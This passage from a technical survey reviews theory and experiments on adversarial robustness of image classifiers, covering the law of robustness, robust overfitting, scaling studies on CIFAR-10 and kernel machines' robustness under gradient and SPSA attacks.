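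The argument is simplest if the labels are coin tosses. If a fixed function has Lipschitz constant L, isoperimetry implies that either the set of inputs where it equals +1 or the set where it equals −1 has probability at most about e^(−d/L²). About half the examples need the rarer value, so the function fits all n of them with probability at most about e^(−nd/L²), ignoring constants in the exponent. A model with p parameters of moderate size can represent only about eᵖ noticeably different functions, up to logarithmic factors. For one of them to fit, p must be at least about nd/L².

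This bound is nearly the best possible. On a high-dimensional sphere, random inputs are far apart, so one can place a smooth bump of the right height at each training input. The resulting function has bounded slopes and needs n(d + 1) parameters.

The requirement is weaker for some data with heavier tails than a Gaussian. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* shows that the same bound holds for such data when p is at most of order n, up to logarithmic factors. For much larger models, the guaranteed slope falls to order n√d/p, and this is the true order for some distributions. The law then requires only about n√d parameters for a smooth fit, instead of nd.

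Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with experiments on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images. If the images vary in only 15 to 150 effective dimensions, nd is between about one and ten million. In other researchers' earlier experiments, robust accuracy jumped from 10 to 90 per cent at about 200,000 parameters and reached 95 per cent at three million. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke suggest that robust networks may need 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, at least ten times as many as robustly trained networks had at the time. They call these comparisons highly speculative. The ImageNet figure assumes about a thousand effective dimensions or more, but they also cite an estimate of 40 dimensions, which would lower the figure to about 560 million parameters, a size already in use.

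In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023) dropped the assumption of isoperimetry and proved a lower bound of order √(n/p) on the Lipschitz constant for any distribution on a bounded space. They also proved that any function that fits the data below the noise level has a Lipschitz constant of at least order n^(1/d), however many parameters it has. As n grows, noisy examples get closer together, so the function must change more steeply between them. This is consistent with Hou and colleagues' result that networks of unlimited width still develop peaks when d is fixed.

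The second bound is uninformative for images, since n^(1/d) is 1.004 for the CIFAR-10 training set. Wu and colleagues suggest using less data or adding extra coordinates when n is very large compared with d. This advice makes sense only for a model that must interpolate. Bubeck and Sellke note that their law does not apply if training stops once the error reaches the noise level.

### Robust overfitting

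Early stopping also helps in adversarial training. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that fitting the training set too closely under attack greatly worsens robust performance on test data, which they call robust overfitting. It occurred on SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, both for attacks with a limit on the change to each pixel and for those with a limit on Euclidean distance. In ordinary training, by contrast, continuing for as long as possible usually does little harm.

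They tried other remedies, including regularisation, which penalises complex solutions, and data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. None of these alone improved much on early stopping. They also saw double descent, in which the test error falls again as a model grows or trains for longer, but it did not explain the overfitting.

Label noise is a plausible cause. In Sanyal and colleagues' two-image task, the network had learned the correctly labelled examples by iteration 20 but not the mislabelled ones, and it had few adversarial examples. By iteration 160 it had also fitted the wrong labels and had many more adversarial examples, mostly close to mislabelled training examples in its internal representation. The experiment used ordinary training, but if adversarial training learns in the same order, that would explain why early stopping helps it.

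Sanyal and colleagues also gave random labels to 15 per cent of MNIST. Ordinary training fitted all of these labels, while adversarial training misclassified 997 training images, 994 of which had random labels. The researchers conclude that adversarial training avoids memorising some label noise. But roughly 8,000 of the random labels must have been wrong, so adversarial training still fitted most of those.

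A classifier that fits a mislabelled example under attack must give the wrong label to the whole ball of radius r around it. This does more damage than fitting the wrong label at a single point, because inputs in the ball are misclassified even without an attack, and inputs up to 2r away are vulnerable. On CIFAR-10, however, no test image lies within 2r of a training image with a different label, so label noise can contribute to robust overfitting there only if the network extends the wrong labels beyond these balls. Human labelling errors also did almost no harm in Paleka and Sanyal's CIFAR-10 experiment, which is further evidence against label noise as the main cause, although they used ordinary training.

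Removing mislabelled examples is not enough to make networks robust either. Sanyal and colleagues found that even when every label is correct, ordinary training produces decision boundaries that are too simple and pass close to the data. Adversarial training produced more complex boundaries with wider margins, but the resulting networks misclassified some rare, correctly labelled examples. Early stopping may therefore reduce accuracy on unusual inputs, which a network has to memorise much as it does wrong labels.

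Theory suggests that robust overfitting is avoidable in principle when the data are clean. Shi, Liu and Cao (2024) prove in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* that infinitely many large networks have almost no training error under attack and still have a low robust error on new inputs, if the data are of good quality and the classes are well separated relative to the perturbation. They construct these networks directly, so the theorem does not show that adversarial training would find one. Hou and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Fu and Wang in which prolonged adversarial training eventually makes very wide networks less robust.

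## Adversarial training in practice, judged against the theory (2018–2026)

Adversarially trained networks still make many errors under attack, even on small images. The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained networks from the leaderboard with ordinary ones. The table gives the most robust network for each dataset and kind of attack.

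| Dataset | Perturbation radius | Robust accuracy | Its ordinary accuracy | Best ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel value | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 in Euclidean distance | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per pixel value | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per pixel value | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

The well-known network that Mahloujifar and colleagues used for comparison in 2019 had a robust accuracy of about 47 per cent on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, so robust accuracy has improved considerably. The newest network on the leaderboard dates from 2024, and later ones may do better.

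The last column overstates the accuracy lost to robustness, because the best ordinary networks also differ from the robust ones in architecture. On ImageNet, where Bunzel could match every robust network with an ordinary one of the same architecture, the average gap in ordinary accuracy was 8.5 percentage points, compared with 17.9 against the best ordinary network.

These robust accuracies are upper limits, since a stronger attack might find more errors. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports results for four robust ImageNet networks on 1,000 images, with perturbations of up to 4/255. The best, a Swin-L network, was 79.7 per cent accurate without an attack and 62.3 per cent accurate under AutoAttack. The four networks were between 1.6 and 4.3 percentage points more accurate under a 100-step gradient attack than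 under AutoAttack. They had trained against only a three-step attack, while the consistency theorems assume that training always finds the worst perturbation.

### More data and larger networks

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how robustness on CIFAR-10 depends on scale. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images from generators of varying quality. With few exceptions, each network saw each image only once, so robust overfitting from repeated passes over the same images was not a factor. They then fitted the test loss under attack with the formula

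loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training images and E the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. Both B and E depend on the quality of the synthetic images.

With high-quality images, the most efficient way to use more computing power is to increase network size (N) and the number of training images (D) at about the same rate. With the poorest images, most of the extra computing power should go into a larger network. The best earlier network, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its training budget. It reached 70.69 per cent robust accuracy at 8/255, while a network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, reached 71.59 per cent.

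Their largest run used 500 million training samples and reached 73.71 per cent. According to the fitted formula, further scaling would bring slow gains that level off at about 90 per cent. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, while their best network took somewhat more than 10²¹. These estimates extrapolate over many orders of magnitude from one family of architectures, so the predicted limit is much less certain than the measured trend.

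Even with perfect synthetic data, the estimated E was about 0.5. If the classes were r-separated and training could reach any function, the loss could come arbitrarily close to 0. A positive limit must therefore come from ambiguous images, the architecture or training method, or an error in the extrapolation.

For models trained without an adversary, model size seems to matter more than the amount of training data. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares 36 vision models under black-box attacks, which do not use a model's internal workings. Ten times as much training data lowered the attacks' success rate by about 3.2 per cent on average, and ten times as many parameters lowered it by about 13.4 per cent. These attacks are much weaker than a search for the worst perturbation, so the figures do not carry over to adversarial training.

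### Images that no longer match their labels

Bartoldson and colleagues also checked whether people could still recognise the attacked images. Their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images under attack, including about 630 that it also misclassified without an attack. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 classified the attacked versions. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four chose the original label, or if one person chose it with high confidence.

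By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39 per cent of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class, so the attack had apparently turned the picture into something else. The rest showed no clear object. Removing the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71 to 79.49 per cent. Invalid images account for about 7 of its 26 points of robust error, and the other 19 come from images that people can still recognise.

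If people also recognised every image the network classified correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.46 per cent. This is close to the limit predicted by the scaling formula, but the agreement may be a coincidence. The human figure depends on which network was attacked and comes from only three people, all members of the team.

A network can have high robust accuracy on natural images without drawing the boundaries between classes where people do. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images, on each of which a pair of robust networks confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Exactly one network in each pair could agree with a person's choice, so agreement had to average one half, but every network was close to that average. A fairer comparison uses 17 robust networks that played no part in generating the images. They agreed with individual people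 67.3 per cent of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3 per cent of the time.

Robust error doesn't depend on how a network classifies such images if they lie more than r from every natural image. A network could therefore minimise robust error and still disagree with people about them.

### The choice of loss

The consistency theorems favour losses such as the ρ-margin loss and the shifted sigmoid over convex ones. Bartoldson and colleagues instead used TRADES, which differs from the worst-case loss in the theorems but fails on the same counterexample. On the uniform ball, the functions fₙ bring both its ordinary loss and its penalty close to their minimum, while the robust error stays at 1.

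This failure can occur only when an attack can make two labels equally likely. Some of the 727 invalid images may be such cases, but the network's other errors are on images that people can still recognise. Improving consistency by changing the loss is therefore unlikely to remove most of the robust error on CIFAR-10.

Optimisation could also cancel any gain. The table gives the steepness of three losses at different values of y·f(x′), where x′ is the attacked input and a negative value means a wrong answer. A training example influences the network in proportion to this steepness.

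| y·f(x′) | Logistic | Shifted sigmoid, τ = 1 | ρ-margin, ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 1 |

At the start of training, the adversary can push most examples across the boundary, where the ρ-margin loss is flat, so the network would hardly learn. With the shifted sigmoid, learning can at least start. One remedy would be to train with a convex loss first and switch later. The flat part could help, though, if the examples that fall on it are mislabelled or have become unrecognisable under attack.

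Neither Bartoldson and colleagues nor the two recent studies of kernel methods described below tried a non-convex loss, so their results do not show whether using one would raise robust accuracy. A fair test would train the same network with convex and non-convex losses against the same attack. A negative result would not contradict the theorems, because they concern two classes, unlimited data, an exact adversary and functions of any form, whereas CIFAR-10 has ten classes and training adjusts the weights of a fixed architecture using a ten-step attack.

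### One radius for every image

Adversarial training normally uses one radius for the whole dataset. The invalid images suggest that 8/255 is too large for some CIFAR-10 images and that the network should be allowed to change its answer on them. Bartoldson and colleagues report preliminary evidence that attacks during training also produce invalid images. The network then learns, for example, to label a picture that looks like a dog as "cat".

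On CIFAR-10, Chowdhury and Urner's rule would not reliably identify the invalid images. The rule sets each image's radius to c times its distance from the nearest differently labelled example. That distance is at least 0.220 for every test image, so c = ½ would give each one a radius of at least 0.110, or 28/255. This is 3.5 times the radius at which the attack makes 727 images unrecognisable. A smaller c would shrink all the radii but would still rank images by pixel distance, and two pictures can differ greatly in their pixels even when there is no doubt about what they show.

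The invalid images are further evidence that classes may not be well separated even when a sample of them is. A change of 8/255 can turn some images into convincing pictures of another class, although the sample contains no picture of another class that close to them.

Leaving the invalid images out of the test amounts to giving them a radius of zero. This raises the measured accuracy by nearly 6 points without improving the network. Experiments with individual radii therefore need a common test at fixed radii. Otherwise, a method can appear more robust only because it uses smaller radii for difficult images.

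The theory behind individual radii assumes that we know where each class can occur, or have enough data to find out. In practice, we have only a sample and a distance measure that poorly matches human judgement. With ten classes, an image may also be close to one class and far from the others, and a single radius ignores the difference.

### Kernel machines without adversarial training

According to the theory, some non-parametric methods become robust without adversarial training. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, tested related methods in November 2026. A kernel machine gives each class a score

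f(x) = α₁K(x, x₁) + … + αₙK(x, xₙ)

and predicts the class with the highest score. Training sets the coefficients α by minimising the squared loss (kernel ridge regression), the hinge loss (a support vector machine, or SVM) or the logistic loss (kernel logistic regression). The Gaussian kernel falls off with the squared distance between x and xᵢ, and the Laplacian kernel with the distance itself.

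Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's theorems do not cover these machines, because their coefficients depend on all the labels and can be negative. Yadav and colleagues also chose the bandwidth for each dataset by ordinary accuracy on validation data, instead of shrinking it as the sample grows.

They mainly used three datasets of 28 by 28 pixel greyscale images: FashionMNIST (clothing), KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) and QMNIST (digits). They also ran smaller experiments on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and three tabular datasets. The next table gives percentage accuracy under a 100-step gradient attack. LeNet is a small convolutional network and WideResNet is a much larger one. None of the models in the table was adversarially trained.

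| Model | FashionMNIST, r = 0 | 8/255 | 20/255 | KMNIST, r = 0 | 8/255 | 20/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | 93.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 98.6 | 95.0 | 30.7 |
| LeNet | 90.5 | 26.9 | 0.2 | 95.5 | 87.3 | 57.6 |
| Ridge regression, Laplacian | 90.3 | 66.3 | 30.4 | 92.6 | 86.7 | 69.5 |
| SVM, Laplacian | 90.0 | 69.1 | 34.8 | 90.5 | 82.9 | 60.4 |
| SVM, Gaussian | 89.6 | 50.7 | 8.3 | 93.1 | 83.0 | 49.5 |
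| Logistic, Laplacian | 88.2 | 73.0 | 48.2 | 92.3 | 85.1 | 62.6 |

On FashionMNIST, the kernel machines are much more robust than the networks at both radii. On KMNIST, both networks are more robust than every kernel machine in the table at 8/255, and the Laplacian kernels lead only at 20/255. On some datasets, then, kernel machines are more robust than networks with ordinary training only at larger radii, although Yadav and colleagues conclude that they are consistently more robust.

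They also compared kernel machines with adversarially trained networks. On KMNIST with perturbations of 40/255, logistic regression with a Gaussian kernel was 73.4 per cent accurate, compared with 28.0 per cent for an adversarially trained LeNet and 20.1 per cent for an adversarially trained fully connected network. The test radius was 2.5 times the 16/255 used to train the two networks. On FashionMNIST, they searched for the smallest perturbation that would make each model misclassify each of 388 images that all models had classified correctly. The median perturbation was larger for kernel logistic regression than for either adversarially trained network.

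The advantage shrinks on colour photographs. On five two-class tasks from CIFAR-10, kernel machines beat fully connected networks by at most about 4 points on four of them. LeNet was more robust than the kernel machines when the attack limited the change to each pixel. These tasks are much easier than the ten-class problem on RobustBench.

A recursive feature machine repeatedly adjusts how a kernel measures distance, based on the directions in which its predictions change most. On SVHN, this raised a Gaussian kernel's ordinary accuracy from 62.6 to 82.5 per cent but lowered its accuracy under adversarial perturbations of size 8/255 from 34.4 to 21.3 per cent. Learning useful features, which networks do much better than fixed kernels, may therefore be one cause of a model's fragility.

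The results also depend heavily on training details that the consistency theorems leave out. On KMNIST at 40/255, the Gaussian kernel kept 73.4 per cent accuracy with the logistic loss but only 12.5 per cent with the squared loss. Both losses are convex, and both fail on the uniform ball in unlimited adversarial training. The models also differed in bandwidth and in how far they were trained, so the loss alone may not explain the gap. In separate tests, kernel machines were more robust with a shorter bandwidth and less robust with a smoother kernel.

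### Whether kernel robustness survives stronger attacks

None of the attacks was designed for kernel machines. Yadav and colleagues used a standard gradient attack and one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, and reported whichever accuracy was lower. They acknowledge that attacks developed for networks may make kernels look more robust than they are, but consider this unlikely because kernel machines should give the attacker a smooth function to follow.

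To check, they ran SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from a model's outputs at random nearby points. It was weaker than the gradient attack on every model they checked from the table above, which they take as evidence that the gradients were not misleading. This evidence is limited because SPSA's gradient estimates were poor. For most models, each estimate used 16 random directions, and in 784 dimensions such an estimate has a correlation of only about 0.14 with the true gradient. SPSA's failure to beat the gradient attack therefore does not prove that the gradient attack is close to the best possible.

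SPSA did lower the accuracy of one method, the random-feature approximation of the Laplacian kernel, well below what the gradient attacks had found, so that method was less robust than it had appeared.

Laplacian logistic regression on FashionMNIST may have a similar problem at large radii. As the radius grew from 32/255 to 55/255, its accuracy fell by 8 points under the gradient attack (from 33.8 to 26.0 per cent) and by 15 points under SPSA (from 45.0 to 30.4 per cent). SPSA, the weaker attack, became nearly as effective, which suggests that the gradient attack had stopped making progress. A kernel machine's scores flatten far from the training data, where all kernel values are close to zero, so gradients there may be of little use to an attack.

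The study also gives two accuracies for the Gaussian SVM on KMNIST at 40/255, 16.2 per cent in the text and 3.9 per cent in the table of gradient attacks, and does not explain the discrepancy. A difference this large matters when the adversarially trained networks score 20 to 28 per cent.

An attack adapted to kernels could start from training images of other classes and move them towards the input, much as Yang and colleagues' region-based attack did for nearest neighbours. That attack showed that nearest neighbours were less than half as robust on digits as they had looked. RobustBench accepts results from adapted attacks because other attacks can overstate robustness in this way. Kernel machines' advantage over ordinary networks on FashionMNIST is large enough to be fairly convincing without such tests, but their advantage over adversarially trained networks is uncertain until someone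 runs them.

### Adversarial training of kernel methods

Kernel machines can also be trained against an adversary. Yadav and colleagues approximate the worst-case loss of each example by its ordinary loss plus r times the sum of the absolute slopes of f at that example. The resulting problem is convex for two classes but not for more, and the approximation is reliable only for small perturbations. On KMNIST, a Gaussian kernel trained this way had an accuracy of 88.4 per cent without an attack and 82.4 per cent under an attack of size 20/255. Training on FashionMNIST took about 24 hours, compared with 30 seconds for ordinary kernel logistic regression and 12 minutes for an adversarially trained LeNet.

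In October 2025, Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, avoided the approximation by changing the adversary. A kernel machine is a linear function of a feature vector φ(x), which may have infinitely many coordinates. Their adversary adds any vector of length at most δ to the features instead of changing the input. For the squared loss, the worst case then has an exact formula:

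(|y − f(x)| + δ‖f‖)²,

where the norm ‖f‖ is the length of f as a vector in feature space and limits how fast f can change. The training problem is convex. The algorithm solves it by repeated kernel ridge regression, updating the weight of each example after every round.

The result also limits the damage from attacks on the input, because moving x changes its features by a known amount. For a Gaussian kernel e^(−γ‖x − x′‖²), a feature radius δ below √2 covers every input perturbation with Euclidean length up to

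√(log(2/(2 − δ²))/γ).

(The published table has δ instead of δ², which overstates this length when δ is below 1.) The feature adversary is stronger than necessary because many feature vectors within distance δ do not correspond to any input.

Ribeiro and colleagues prove that if δ shrinks like 1/√n, the squared error on unperturbed training inputs is of order 1/√n or lower, and the user doesn't need to know the noise level. This δ gives good ordinary predictions but little protection against an adversary of fixed strength. For example, with 60,000 images of 28 by 28 pixels and γ = 1/8, an attack of 8/255 per pixel can move an image by a Euclidean distance of 0.88. Covering that distance requires δ to be about 0.43. With δ = 1/√n, or about 0.004, the guarantee covers a distance of only about 0.008.

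This method removes one difference between theory and practice, the approximate search for the worst perturbation. Others remain, because it penalises functions with a large norm instead of searching freely over all functions, and its error bounds are for regression, not classification.

The feature-space argument could also help establish how robust kernel machines are, because it gives a guarantee that holds against any attack. Suppose the score of the correct class exceeds that of another class by m, and the difference between the two score functions has norm N. The adversary cannot change the prediction to the other class unless it moves the features by at least m/N. In the example with 28 by 28 images, an image is therefore safe from perturbations of up to 8/255 if m exceeds 0.43N for every other class. A function that separates 60,000 images probably has a norm much larger than most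 of its margins, so this test may certify few images. The true robust accuracy would then lie between a low guaranteed value and the higher value measured under attack.
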